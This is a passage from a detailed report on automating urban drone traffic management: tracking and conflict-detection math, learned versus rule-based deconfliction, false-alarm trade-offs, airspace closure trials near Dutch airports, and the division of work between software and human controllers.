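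new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction), with K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the report. Suppose the filter predicts that a drone is 100 metres along a street, with a typical error of 5 metres. A report then puts it at 112 metres, with a typical error of 10 metres. K is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 102.4 metres.

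The filter can also discard reports that are far from its prediction. In this example, prediction and report would typically differ by about 11 metres (the square root of 125), so a gap of 12 metres is ordinary. A gap of 80 metres is about seven times the typical difference, and the filter would treat the report as faulty. But a drone that drops after a motor failure also produces reports far from the prediction, so the filter may discard the first evidence of an emergency. One remedy is to discard a single odd report but restart the track if the next ones agree with it.

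Nagel, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes combining position broadcasts with data from radar, infrared cameras and stereo cameras in such a filter. The filter would give less weight to noisy or late measurements, and the radar and cameras would also detect aircraft that broadcast nothing. The proposal appears in an abstract for the Innovative Air Mobility Symposium's *Overcoming Challenges and Shaping the Future of Innovative Air Mobility* (2025), which gives no test results.

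### Checking a drone against its plan

The simplest rule for conformance monitoring raises an alert as soon as one reported position is outside the drone's volume and its tolerance, but position errors would then trigger alerts for drones flying correctly near the edge. Waiting for three outside positions in a row delays the alert by two seconds at one report a second. If each report had an independent 5% chance of falling outside by mistake, the chance of three in a row would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The chance is higher over a city, where errors are not always independent, because a satellite signal reflected off a glass tower can shift every report for several seconds.

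The rule must cover time as well as place, because a drone that follows its route exactly but runs two minutes late may be in a volume now reserved for another flight.

If the provider adds a machine-learning program to get earlier warnings, it has to weigh the seconds gained against the extra false alarms. The provider should also keep the fixed boundary active as a backup, in case the program fails on an unfamiliar type of drone.

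### The conflict test

Badea, Morfin Veytia and colleagues, in *Very-low-level U-space Conflict Detection and Resolution*, distinguish conflicts from intrusions. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the minimum distance, and an intrusion occurs when they do.

The basic test assumes that both aircraft keep their present speed and course. Let **r** be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and **v** the velocity of B relative to A. After t seconds, their relative position will be **r** + **v**t, and the distance between them is smallest at

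t\* = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**).

If t\* is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart, and the closest moment from now on is the present. If t\* is later than the look-ahead time T, the test stops at T. Let τ be t\* limited in this way to the range from 0 to T. The two aircraft are in conflict if and only if

|**r** + **v**τ| < D,

where D is the minimum distance. If both fly with exactly the same velocity, the distance never changes and the test uses the present one. For aircraft at different heights, the software also checks whether the vertical gap falls below its own minimum during the same seconds.

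In an invented example, drone A flies east at 15 m/s. Drone B is 300 metres east and 240 metres south of A, and flies north at 15 m/s. Then **r** = (300, −240), **v** = (−15, 15) and t\* = 8,100 / 450 = 18 seconds. B will then be 30 metres east and 30 metres north of A, or 42 metres away. This is a conflict if the minimum distance is 50 metres and the look-ahead time is 30 seconds.

A thousand drones form 499,500 pairs. A computer can test all of them every second, which no team of controllers could do.

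### What wind, delay and position error do to it

The test is exact about a future in which nothing changes. Small departures from that future move the answer across the threshold, as the same two drones show:

| What is different | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 m |
| A headwind slows A by 2 m/s | 70 m |
| A tailwind speeds A up by 2 m/s | 19 m |
| B's position is two seconds old, so B is really 30 m further north | 64 m |

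With the headwind or the old position, the test raises an alarm about two drones that would have passed safely. With some other starting positions, the same errors would make the test miss a real conflict. Software can correct for an old report by projecting the aircraft's position forward along its course, provided the report carries an accurate time and the aircraft has not turned since.

Late traffic data are normal. *Manned Traffic Information Quality of Service*, a specification in the SWIM Registry, requires data from one feed of crewed traffic to arrive within the time limit from the airspace risk assessment at least 99% of the time. A feed could meet this requirement and still be late for 14 minutes a day.

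Errors in speed matter more the further ahead the software looks. If each drone has a typical position error σₚ and a typical speed error σᵥ in a given direction, and the errors are independent, the typical error in their predicted relative position after t seconds is

√(2(σₚ² + t²σᵥ²)).

If each aircraft's position is uncertain by 5 metres and its velocity by 0.5 m/s, the uncertainty in the predicted distance between two aircraft is about 15 metres after 18 seconds and 43 metres after a minute, which is almost as large as the 50-metre minimum separation. A long look-ahead time therefore causes many false alarms, while a short one leaves little time to act.

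Badea and colleagues study drones that fly above streets, between buildings. They found that straight-line prediction works well in open airspace and on street grids, but less well where drones must follow winding streets, such as those in the centres of Vienna and Rotterdam, and turn often. Their alternative considers every street the other drone might take and finds all the crossings where the two could meet. The drone further from the nearest such crossing prepares to stop before it, but brakes only at the last moment that still allows a safe stop. Many false conflicts therefore disappear before either drone slows down.

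In simulation, this worst-case method performed much better than straight-line prediction over such streets, and at least as well as methods in which drones share their intended routes. Stronger wind raised the number of intrusions only modestly. Late departures did more harm when drones had to keep to an exact timetable, because the drones sped up to make up lost time. The simulations used a single type of drone and left out take-off and landing. Stopping in mid-air also suits multicopters far better than winged drones, many of which cannot hover.

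### Who should resolve a conflict

A central system tracks traffic across the whole area, so it can make other drones give way to an ambulance drone, avoid sending a drone from one conflict into another, and tell only one of two drones to move. But each command has to travel from the ground to the drone, and if the link or the central computer fails, every drone loses its protection at once.

On-board resolution keeps working without the link and reacts faster. Speed matters because two drones flying towards each other at 15 m/s each get 30 metres closer every second. Nagel calculates how far apart drones need to be for reaction times of two, three and four seconds. Going from two to four seconds adds 60 metres in this head-on case. But an on-board system only has information about its local area, and two drones with different software may both turn the same way.

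Badea and colleagues argue that a central service should limit how much traffic enters each crossing and that the drones should resolve the conflicts that remain. They also tested a shared service that published where conflicts were building up and let each drone decide whether to go around. At high traffic levels, this reduced intrusions by up to 30% and made the average flight less than 6% longer. At very low levels, the detours brought no benefit because there were too few conflicts to reveal the trouble spots.

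To avoid a collision in the last seconds, DLR's plan relies on ACAS sXu, a small-drone version of a collision-avoidance system developed for the FAA. Engineers calculate the best manoeuvre for each kind of encounter beforehand and store the results in tables, so the drone only has to look it up. Nagel suggests a simpler set of tables as a fallback. A collision-avoidance system is most useful if it has its own sensors. If it depends on the same position reports as the central service, a bad report disables both.

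### Fixed rules against learned methods

*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in simulated drone deliveries over Frisco, near Dallas. Two companies each flew ten drones along four fixed routes with two merging points and a crossing. Every three seconds, each drone could speed up, slow down or hold its speed.

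The learned programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and adjusts itself according to a score. The score penalised drones for coming within 500 metres of each other, with the heaviest penalty below 100 metres, which counted as a near-collision. It also included smaller penalties for delay and unnecessary speed changes. Each company trained its own program over 2,500 simulated runs without seeing the other's. The rival fixed-rule program accounted for traffic on merging routes and drones coming up from behind.

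In the main comparison, company A had faster drones with longer-range sensors:

| Company A / company B | Near-collisions per run | Drones out of 20 that finished | Average flight time, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules / rules | 0.77 | 18.5 | 5.9 / 7.1 min |
| Learned / learned | 0.22 | 19.6 | 7.2 / 8.9 min |
| Learned / rules | 0.006 | 20.0 | 6.6 / 7.6 min |

Drones guided by two learned programs had 71% fewer near-collisions than drones guided by two sets of rules, but their flights took almost a quarter longer. When both companies flew the faster drones, near-collisions fell from 0.53 to 0.30 and flight times rose by almost half. Some of the extra safety may therefore come from flying more slowly, and a programmer could also write slower flight into the rules.

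The mixed pair had the fewest near-collisions in both comparisons, at 0.006 and 0.14 per run. A learned program may find it easier to adapt to a partner that always behaves the same way than to one that is also learning. This result could be encouraging for a city where companies use different software, but the learned program had trained with this particular set of rules and might do worse with another.

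Sharifi and colleagues also warn of unfairness to the company with weaker drones. When both companies used learned programs, its flights took 24% longer than its rival's. But its flights took 21% longer even when both used rules, and its drones' top speed was a third lower, so the hardware probably explains most of the gap.

Even the better results are far from what aviation would accept. With two learned programs, there were 0.22 near-collisions per run, or about one every 12 hours of drone flight. If one near-collision in a hundred became a collision, as SafeTeam's risk assistant assumes, there would be a collision roughly every 1,200 flight hours. The assistant's limit, which is for crewed aircraft, is one every ten million flight hours. The scenario was deliberately congested and had no pre-flight deconfliction, so real traffic should be much safer, but tactical resolution clearly cannot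 keep drones apart on its own. However, the drones had perfect information about their neighbours, and the tests used the same routes as the training.

Language models do much worse at this task. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained a small seven-billion-parameter model on 38,000 examples of traffic situations paired with the right response. Its accuracy on new examples rose from 27% to 88%, but errors accumulated when it had to make a series of decisions. In three simulated scenarios, each run ten times, only 52% to 77% of the drones it controlled finished without a near-collision.

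The model also needed about 0.2 seconds per drone, so handling a hundred drones one after another would take 20 seconds on the same hardware. A newer model might be more accurate, but the more basic objection is that the "right" responses came from a fixed-rule program that already answers instantly and gives the same answer every time. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei conclude that language models cannot yet replace established methods here.

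Another concern is that existing reinforcement-learning methods often generalise poorly when an attacker disturbs their inputs, according to *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025). A learned program can still propose manoeuvres if fixed rules check each one before the drone carries it out. The rules apply the conflict test to the proposed speed or course and, if it would create another conflict, substitute a standard response such as slowing down.

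### Why most alarms are false

Imagine a city with 10,000 flights a day, of which 10 deviate dangerously. The alarm detects 99% of the dangerous deviations and also goes off on 1% of the other flights. All these numbers are invented. On an average day there will be

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms, and 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false ones.

Only 9.9 of 109.8 alarms are real, or about one in eleven. Although the system classifies 99% of flights correctly, most of its alarms are false because harmless flights outnumber dangerous ones by almost a thousand to one.

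Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per flight is hard to achieve. A ten-minute flight checked once a second is checked 600 times. If errors were independent, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 60,000 times to stay within that rate.

The provider can adjust the alarm in several ways, with very different effects:

| Alarm | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real | Dangerous deviations missed |
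|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.9 | 100 | 9% | 1 in 10 days |
| Detects 99.9% instead of 99% | 10 | 100 | 9% | 1 in 100 days |
| False alarms on 0.1% of flights instead of 1% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% | 1 in 10 days |
| Higher threshold: detects 90%, false alarms on 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1 a day |
| A second check that confirms 95% of true alarms and 5% of false ones | 9.4 | 5 | 65% | 6 in 10 days |

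Better detection makes the city safer but does not increase the share of alarms that are real. Raising the threshold removes most false alarms, but the system then misses a deviation every day. The second check's good results assume that its errors are independent of the first alarm's. If both use the same faulty position report, the second check will confirm the error.

The right alarm threshold depends on the response an alarm triggers. When one alarm in eleven is real, responding automatically to every alarm is worthwhile if preventing one dangerous deviation does more good than about ten false responses do harm. Slowing a parcel drone for ten seconds easily meets this condition, but ordering it to land in the nearest park or calling a person who also has other work may not. A provider could therefore set a low threshold for automatic responses that cause little disruption and a higher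 one for alarms that reach people, who are likely to take an alarm less seriously if ten out of eleven have been false.

EASA's *Easy Access Rules for U-space* (2024) call for alerts that attract the operator's attention without causing undue nuisance, and recommend using more than one channel, such as a flashing display with a sound. The guidance lists eight kinds of event that may need immediate attention, including an approaching crewed aircraft, unauthorised traffic and a failure of the service itself. It does not set an acceptable number of false alarms. An operator with forty drones could receive forty alerts about the same event, so the software should group alerts that have the same cause.

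### What monitoring cannot see

An area that looks empty on the screen may contain an aircraft whose position is not being received. A paraglider may carry no transmitter, or a pilot may have mounted a portable one where the fuselage blocks its signal. A pilot who sees a fault warning on the device has to leave U-space as soon as possible. But if the device appears to work and its signal never arrives, the pilot wrongly assumes that drone operators know about the aircraft.

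EASA acknowledges this gap when it describes position reporting. There is no real-time check that the provider receives an aircraft's signal. Providers must respond if a signal they were receiving disappears or develops gaps, but they need not act if they detect a crewed aircraft that has never reported its position or whose reports are misleading. EASA says both rules may change. For now, drone operators are supposed to take "appropriate actions" in such cases, under procedures that are still undefined.

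Interference with satellite signals is harder to handle because it can affect every drone in a district at once. A jammer drowns out the weak signal with noise. The receivers lose their position but usually detect the loss, so the operators know something is wrong. A spoofer transmits false signals that produce a believable but wrong position. Suppose the false position drifts east by one metre per second. The autopilot steers west to compensate, and after a minute the drone is 60 metres off its route while its reports still place it on the route. Conformance monitoring therefore detects no deviation, the tracker has no sudden jump to reject, and the conflict test uses the false position.

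Only a measurement that does not depend on the satellite signal can expose this. Radar can provide one, and a drone can provide another by matching camera images of the streets below to a map. Ground receivers can also locate a transmitter from the slightly different times at which its signal reaches them, regardless of the position reported in the message.

The monitoring system itself can also have faults that are hard to notice. When a drone's position reports stop, a tracker normally extends its track along the last course for a few seconds to cover short gaps. If a software fault removes that time limit, a drone that has crashed will appear to keep flying its planned route. An alarm that relies on the tracker's data will not sound, because the track shows no deviation from that route.

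A second alarm helps only if it does not share the first one's fault, so a second copy of the same program gives little protection. Suppose each of two alarms is out of action for one hour in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both are out for one hour in a million. If one fault in ten affects both, for example through a shared clock or map, both are out for about one hour in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

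EASA's U-space guidance recommends that a provider tell operators within 30 seconds of discovering that its service has degraded. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 450 metres in that time. Drones should therefore have a standard response to missing data, such as slowing down or holding position, that they start without waiting for the message.

### What can run without a person watching

Tracking, conformance monitoring and conflict detection can run unattended. They repeat the same calculation thousands of times a second, and a person watching the screen would base any judgement on the same tracks. What they need is a check that does not fail together with them:

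| Part | Without a person watching? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Position reporting | Yes | Radar, cameras or ground receivers that locate the transmitter |
| Tracking | Yes | A separate timer that raises an alarm when the last report is too old |
| Conformance monitoring | Yes, with fixed rules | A simulated drone that regularly leaves its volume; the alarm must sound each time |
| Conflict detection | Yes | A second program, written separately, that uses the original reports instead of the tracks |
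| Alerting | Yes | Confirmation from the operator's system, and a second channel if none arrives |
| Resolution by fixed rules | Yes, for traffic and weather covered by tests | On-board collision avoidance with its own sensors |
| Resolution by a learned program | Only if fixed rules check every manoeuvre | A monitor that hands over to fixed rules outside the program's operating conditions |

Torens and Gupta, also at DLR, are developing a monitor of the kind in the last row. In the method they describe at the Innovative Air Mobility Symposium, engineers specify the program's operating conditions in a formal model, generate test scenarios inside and at the edges of those conditions, and use the same model to supervise the program in operation. They simulate conditions including rain, fog and daylight. The work is at an early stage, and the monitor can only check conditions that engineers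 thought to include in the model.

The software should call a person when its sources conflict or the usual response has failed, for example when a radar detection has no matching report, a drone does not respond to commands, or twenty tracks vanish in the same minute. Without waiting for an answer, it should take precautions that cause little disruption, such as refusing new take-offs nearby and slowing the drones around the affected area. The person can then find out whether the cause is a broken antenna, a jammer or an aircraft in trouble, which may not be clear from the tracks alone.

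## Closing airspace and handling emergencies

Rescue helicopters and failing drones need airspace that other flights have already reserved. Software can find the affected flights and send them orders within seconds. A person still has to decide whether a closure is worth the disruption and what to do about a drone that does not respond. Most of the evidence on how to divide this work between software and people comes from simulators and the airspace around two Dutch airports.

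### Who may close airspace

The European Union's U-space regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires a state that places U-space inside controlled airspace to keep drones apart from the crewed aircraft under air traffic control. A companion regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) gives this task to air traffic control units. When demand from crewed traffic changes at short notice, these units temporarily shrink the area open to drones by moving its sides, floor or ceiling.

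EASA advises controllers to close airspace only if crewed and uncrewed aircraft might otherwise collide, since a closure requires changes to flight authorisations and may force drones to land. Controllers should also give priority to special operations, whether a drone or a crewed aircraft performs them. A drone searching for a missing child could therefore keep its airspace while a sightseeing aeroplane waits.

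The U-space regulation does not cover military and other state aircraft, but states may restrict drone airspace for them, permanently or at short notice (EUR-Lex lists this among the regulation's aims). Outside controlled airspace, no controller can reconfigure the airspace, so a rescue pilot there depends on drone operators to keep out of the way unless the state has set a restriction.

### From request to reopening

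Two European research projects, AURA and its successor ENSURE, developed a procedure for dynamic airspace reconfiguration. It divides controlled airspace near airports into predefined blocks, which air traffic control can lend to U-space and take back. A controller may request a block for crewed aircraft, such as a rescue helicopter, or a service provider may request one for drones. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) tested the requests for drones. The time frames and decision points are generally the same for both kinds of request, according to Teutsch, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Tactical Drone Mission Changes*.

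For a request from the drone side, the ENSURE procedure has seven steps:

1. Drone operators file their plans. The service provider combines them, works out which blocks the flights need and when, and sends one request through the common information service.
2. An airspace manager, who belongs to air traffic control, assesses the effect on crewed traffic. Moving a slider on the screen shows which blocks will be active at a later time and where aircraft will probably be.
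3. The manager accepts or rejects the request. After a rejection, the provider informs the operators, who change their plans and try again.
4. About ten minutes before the change, the blocks appear on controllers' screens with a countdown.
5. Four minutes before the change, the provider warns drone operators and the air traffic control system warns controllers. Both sides have two minutes to confirm that they will comply.
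6. The block changes hands.
7. Before the block returns to normal use, both sides receive another warning, and someone confirms that no drones remain inside.

When a controller closes drone airspace, the warning in step 5 is the drones' signal to leave.

Reopening airspace caused problems. In AURA's simulations, controllers asked for more direct information about whether drones were still using a block, so that they could resume normal traffic sooner. In ENSURE, some blocks returned to the controllers and closed again shortly afterwards, because the requests followed the drones' plans exactly. These openings were too short for controllers to prepare traffic to use them. *UAS In-flight Mission Changes* (Teutsch, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that providers avoid gaps of less than ten minutes between closures.

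### Why AURA added an airspace manager

In October 2022, NLR and the German Aerospace Center simulated drone emergencies around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. A tower controller and an approach controller handled 29 take-offs and landings an hour on one runway, with drone airspace over the nearby cities. Teutsch, Petersen and colleagues, in *On the Impact of UAS Contingencies on ATC Operations in Shared Airspace*, describe four scenarios:

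- A drone inspecting the runway broke down and landed on it.
- An air taxi crossing the airport had a medical emergency on board and landed beside the terminal area.
- A drone photographing a motorway had a system failure and had to leave its reserved airspace.
- Uncrewed search-and-rescue aircraft needed corridors between hospitals and the port.

For the runway scenario, the team also flew a real drone at a German test centre and showed it on the screen as if it were in Rotterdam.

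The researchers added the airspace manager because they feared that negotiating over drone airspace would distract the two controllers from separating aircraft. They saw the role as a possible step towards full automation. Teutsch writes in *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Drones with Varying Mission Requirements* that the researchers assumed drone emergencies raised too many unusual considerations for existing software to handle. A separate proposed role, the traffic coordinator, would oversee the drones themselves.

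The controllers worked through the emergencies with and without the manager. With the manager, their average workload was slightly lower and their situation awareness slightly better, and the approach controller rated safety higher. All aircraft kept at least the assumed minimum distances from drone airspace.

This is only weak evidence for the manager role. Drone operators telephoned the controllers in the runs without a manager. In the runs with one, the controllers also had a new display that showed the requested blocks, which may account for some of the improvement. Practice may also have helped, because the two sets of runs took place on different days and the researchers did not balance their order.

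The manager took one to two minutes to assess and discuss a request, and the controllers needed a few more minutes to move their traffic. AURA calls an unexpected event a contingency if there are minutes to deal with it, and an emergency if there are only seconds. In an emergency, the manager could only activate the block the system proposed. Teutsch and colleagues conclude that the system should send such requests directly to the affected controllers.

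The controllers had reservations because they did not know what a failing drone would do next or whether it would stay inside its new block, and they disliked having drone emergencies disrupt large passenger aircraft. The simulations also assumed that the service provider would agree to every change the manager made, but a real operator may have a drone that cannot wait for a later slot.

### What ENSURE automated

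ENSURE replaced AURA's negotiations with a decision to accept or reject each request. Software combined the drone plans, identified the necessary blocks of airspace, projected future traffic and ran the timers and warnings. If a drone had to follow its emergency plan outside its block, software could generate the request for more airspace. A person still decided on ordinary requests. The researchers mention machine learning only as a possibility for later work.

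The test case involved naval drones over the North Sea, near the approach routes into Amsterdam Airport Schiphol. Its results apply only indirectly to a city, where most drones would fly lower and in greater numbers.

In early 2025, three former controllers took part in five simulation runs, one as airspace manager and two as approach controllers. The controller for the western approach, whose airspace the drones needed, had by far the highest workload and rated trust in the automation at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The other two rated it at about 4. Teutsch and colleagues note that the manager saw the whole request early, while the western controller saw the blocks only ten minutes before they became active.

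When traffic was heavy, the western controller had too little time to work out the height limits of the drone blocks, and so sent airliners around them instead of over them, sometimes before the blocks were active. A closure can therefore take much more airspace out of use than the area outlined on the map.

In the final trial in January 2026, NLR varied how much notice the controllers received. A real drone flew at a test site in Marknesse, and the simulator displayed it near Schiphol. With about ten minutes' notice, the western controller's workload was high but manageable. With less than six minutes, the system no longer gave enough support. With no notice, the controller reported extreme effort, and situation awareness was 3 on the six-point scale, down from 5 in undisturbed traffic.

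The airspace manager's workload stayed low throughout. The manager took over the decision, but this did not reduce the western controller's workload enough, because that controller still had to reroute the airliners. Adding a separate manager to handle requests therefore does little for the controller who has to carry them out.

The manager's display had faults too. It put current and requested blocks in separate layers, so the manager had to switch between them to find the differences. In one of the 2025 runs, the manager could not tell whether a new request replaced the previous one or added to it. Overall trust in the final trial was about 3 out of 6, and usability about 50 out of 100, although both had improved since earlier tests.

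The trial compared traffic with drone requests to traffic without them, so it measured how much disruption the drones caused but not whether the tools worked better than a telephone. The ratings for each position also came from only one person.

The six-minute limit needs new tests before it is applied to rescue flights in cities. Controllers near Schiphol needed that time to move airliners, but a rescue helicopter needs drones moved out of its way, and a small drone can leave a narrow corridor in about a minute. NLR's trials did not measure how quickly dozens of drones would clear an area.

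Planners could make some decisions in advance by setting what each block may be used for when they design the airspace. Software would then apply those decisions to each request. The controllers in the 2025 simulations suggested that blocks with no effect on crewed traffic could switch to drone use automatically, with only a notice to the manager. Blocks beside a busy approach would open only for high-priority missions.

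### Drones that fail or stray

A drone that has lost its control link cannot receive an order to leave. But its flight request included a plan for losing the link, so software can predict its path and keep other drones away from it. If the path stays inside airspace already reserved for drones, controllers of crewed traffic do not need to act.

If the emergency plan takes the drone further, ENSURE's software requests the extra blocks and skips the planning steps. The airspace manager only acknowledges the request, and the blocks appear on the controllers' screens at once. The manager can use any time left before the drone arrives to help the controllers prepare.

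A drone that leaves its block without a known plan is harder to handle, because nobody knows which airspace to reserve. ENSURE then shows the controllers the drone's reported position and a proximity warning. In the January 2026 trial, the warning came 30 seconds before the drone reached the boundary, 20 seconds before, or only at the boundary. The western controller's situation awareness was best with 30 seconds, which Teutsch and colleagues recommend as the minimum. With 20 seconds, neither the controller nor the manager really noticed the drone among the other traffic.

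Over a city, a 30-second warning would have to depend on the drone's course as well as its distance from the boundary. In a block one kilometre wide, a warning based on distance alone would sound for a drone flying at 15 m/s everywhere except in a 100-metre-wide strip down the middle. The software should therefore raise the alarm only if the drone is heading out of the block and its authorised route does not turn back in time.

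In the trial, reserving extra blocks of airspace without notice took the controller more effort than dealing with one stray drone. But airliners were delayed less and flew less extra distance when the drone had an emergency plan and a reserved area than when it strayed without them. An emergency plan is therefore useful even if it makes the controller busier in the first minute.

### When controllers steer drones with no-fly areas

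Controllers are used to directing individual aircraft, and in one study many of them tried to do the same with tools meant for closing airspace. In *Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation*, Janisch, Wen and colleagues had ten controllers, eight of them current or former tower controllers, keep drones away from crewed aircraft in a simulation of Rotterdam The Hague Airport. They took part from home through a web browser, in three 15-minute scenarios that each had 20 to 22 drones and five crewed aircraft.

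The controllers could close areas on a map, and an automatic traffic system would send the drones around them. They could also order a drone to circle, resume its flight, go to a landing site or land immediately, but they could not give it a new route.

Three of the ten participants closed large areas and left the routing to the automatic system, as the designers had intended. The other seven placed small no-fly areas in front of individual drones to push them onto a particular path. The drones sometimes went around the wrong side and caused new conflicts. Each closure also diverted other drones that the controller had not meant to move. On average, participants changed the number of closed areas 37 times in 15 minutes. By comparison, a concept for high-altitude airspace allows one reconfiguration every 20 minutes.

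Drones and crewed aircraft came too close 17 times, meaning within both 1,000 metres horizontally and 500 feet vertically. Five cases involved rescue helicopters. In the worst one, a helicopter and a surveillance drone were 46 metres apart horizontally and 19 feet vertically.

All 17 cases occurred among six of the seven controllers who steered individual drones. If strategy made no difference, the chance that all six would come from that group would be 7 in 210, or one in 30. This suggests that strategy mattered, but the controllers chose their own, so those who closed large areas may also have been more careful in other ways. The researchers had also asked everyone to disrupt the drones as little as possible, which may have encouraged small closures.

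Janisch and colleagues attribute seven of the cases that ended badly to misjudged distances and four to reliance on a warning tool that ignored height. Overload does not explain the result, because the participants had no other duties and could not give instructions to the crewed aircraft. In the cases that ended badly, they had begun examining the conflict more than two minutes earlier on average. The participants nevertheless rated their safety performance highly, so a city should not rely on controllers' opinions alone when it tests such tools.

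The system should show controllers the consequences of a closure before it takes effect. When a controller outlines an area, the screen could display the new route of every affected drone and mark any conflicts those routes would create. It should also show the minimum horizontal and vertical distances. Controllers should have a separate command for moving a single drone, so that they do not have to close airspace to everyone else.

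Janisch and colleagues also suggest training controllers to close larger areas, or letting the traffic system close areas around crewed aircraft automatically. Improving the tool for closing airspace may not be enough, because most participants in the experiment steered drones individually even though they could close the airspace along an aircraft's path with one click.

Nine of the ten participants thought the work required a separate airspace manager. This would relieve the tower controller, but a manager who arranges closures minutes ahead may not be the right person to stop a collision seconds away. The procedure has to specify who gives the order in that case.

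### Passing one order to many aircraft

A human order such as "avoid the corridor between the station and the hospital" is too vague for an automated aircraft. Software has to work out which aircraft the order applies to, give each one a route and check that each has accepted it.

*Agent 3, change your route* (Kim and Kim, 2023) sets out these steps for air taxis. In its example, a manager at a landing site notices growing delays and asks the traffic system to divert arrivals. The system finds six aircraft that are heading to that site and have not yet entered the congested corridor. It sends the new route directly to the four within its radio coverage. It then queries neighbouring traffic systems to find out which of them can reach the other two, and has the order relayed. The manager receives confirmation only after the aircraft have changed their plans.

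Kim and Kim wrote the example as a logic program, in which all six aircraft changed course. The result shows that the steps are consistent with one another, but not how long they would take, because the aircraft did not actually move in the program and no message got lost. The work is an early sketch, and they propose adding a language model later so that managers can talk to the system in ordinary language. The system should then show managers how it has interpreted an order before it sends anything, as it should with flight requests made the same way.

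Some aircraft will be unable to comply. Suppose a drone has five minutes of battery left and is four minutes from its destination. A 3 km detour at 15 m/s would add 200 seconds, so the drone would run out of power more than two minutes before arriving. Its operator has to reject the detour and propose a landing site instead. The traffic system must treat a refusal differently from no response, because an aircraft whose operator has refused an order is still under control.

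Drones also use up their batteries while they wait. In the simulation by Janisch and colleagues, some drones circled outside a closed area until it reopened, and any drone that reached the limit of its endurance flew to the nearest landing site. A long closure can therefore create new emergencies some minutes after it begins. Before confirming a long closure, the software should calculate when each waiting drone will have to land and whether the landing sites have room.

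If an aircraft does not answer, the software can repeat the order through another channel and apply the emergency plan on file. If the aircraft still transmits its position, anyone can see whether it is following that plan. If it has stopped transmitting, the only safe assumption is that it could be anywhere within its range, so other aircraft have to stay out of that area.

### A rescue helicopter and 40 drones

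In this invented example, a rescue helicopter has to fly low through U-space to a road accident. It will enter U-space in four minutes. The corridor along its path is 6 km long, extends 1,000 metres to either side, and ends at the accident. Drones in the area fly no higher than 120 metres and no faster than 15 m/s, so a drone in the middle of the corridor needs about 67 seconds at top speed to reach the side.

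| Time before arrival | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | The pilot asks for a direct low route. The controller decides that the collision risk justifies a closure. | Judgement |
| 3:50 | Software outlines the corridor and finds 40 drones inside and 12 about to enter. | Calculation |
| 3:45 | The rescue flight takes priority over ordinary flights. The 12 drones wait outside, and nobody may take off into the corridor. | Rule |
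| 3:40 | Software tests the exit routes. Of the 40 drones, 36 can leave by a side and three have to land at listed sites because their batteries are low. The last one carries blood and would arrive six minutes late. | Calculation |
| 3:35 | The providers send orders to the 39 ordinary drones. | Rule |
| 3:30 | The blood delivery is also a special operation, so the priority rule does not settle the matter. The airspace manager sees that the hospital needs the blood within half an hour and orders the detour. | Judgement |
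| 3:15 | Software counts 37 confirmations. Two drones have not answered. | Calculation |
| 3:10 | One of the two still transmits its position. Software applies its lost-link plan, which is to land on a riverbank inside the corridor, and keeps other drones away. | Rule |
| 3:00 | The other drone last reported its position at 3:20, near the start of the corridor. Software calculates that it could be 3 km from there when the helicopter arrives. | Calculation |
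| 2:30 | The controller warns the pilot. They agree that the helicopter will cross at 300 metres and descend only over the last kilometre. | Judgement |
| 1:00 | Software confirms that 39 drones have left or landed. One is still missing. | Calculation |

The decision to stay high depends on the assumption that the missing drone is below 120 metres and has not reached the place where the helicopter descends. The helicopter needs 100 seconds to fly the 6 km corridor at 60 m/s. By then, 300 seconds after the drone's last report, the drone could be 4.5 km from the start, still short of that place. With a tailwind of 5 m/s, it could have covered the full 6 km. If its autopilot is faulty, it might also have climbed above 120 metres. The software can calculate each of these cases, but the controller and pilot have to decide how much risk the patient's condition justifies.

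Expecting the people involved to make three decisions in 90 seconds is optimistic, since assessing and discussing a single request took one to two minutes in AURA. The software therefore needs a safe default for each decision. If the manager has not decided about the blood delivery after 20 seconds, the drone should take the detour, because only the helicopter has people on board. If the controller has not dealt with the missing drone, the software should at least show the area where it could be on the screen, so that the pilot is not told the corridor is clear.

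After the helicopter lands, the crew expects to leave again in 15 minutes, and the manager has to decide whether to reopen the corridor in the meantime. If the software admits one drone every ten seconds, letting in the 34 that flew out and the 12 that waited takes about seven and a half minutes. The drones would have to start leaving four minutes before the helicopter departs, so the last ones to enter would have only about three and a half minutes to use the corridor. Keeping it closed and rerouting the drones is probably better, unless the crew at the accident expects a longer stay.

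## AI assistants tested with controllers

Several European research teams have designed assistants that divide work between software and people more systematically than in the rescue example. The two meant for urban traffic have the least supporting evidence. Controllers have evaluated three others, designed for conventional air traffic control, in workshops or simulators, but most of these studies involved few controllers.

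### HAIKU's assistant for urban traffic

HAIKU, a European research project that began in September 2022, set out to build six "intelligent assistants" for aviation, including one for the proposed traffic coordinator. Linköping University led work on that assistant with support from LFV, the Swedish air navigation provider, and started from its own urban traffic simulator, UTM City. According to Linköping University's *HAIKU*, the assistant was to help coordinators with repetitive tasks, traffic monitoring and non-standard situations before and during flights.

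Other HAIKU researchers describe the system as much more independent. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan (2024) places it in EASA's category 3A. He describes it as an "executive agent" that handles most of the traffic, while a human overseer intervenes only when necessary. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) call it an executive AI "manager". But the project's official report for the period up to February 2024, *Periodic Reporting for period 1* (CORDIS), again calls it an assistant to the coordinator.

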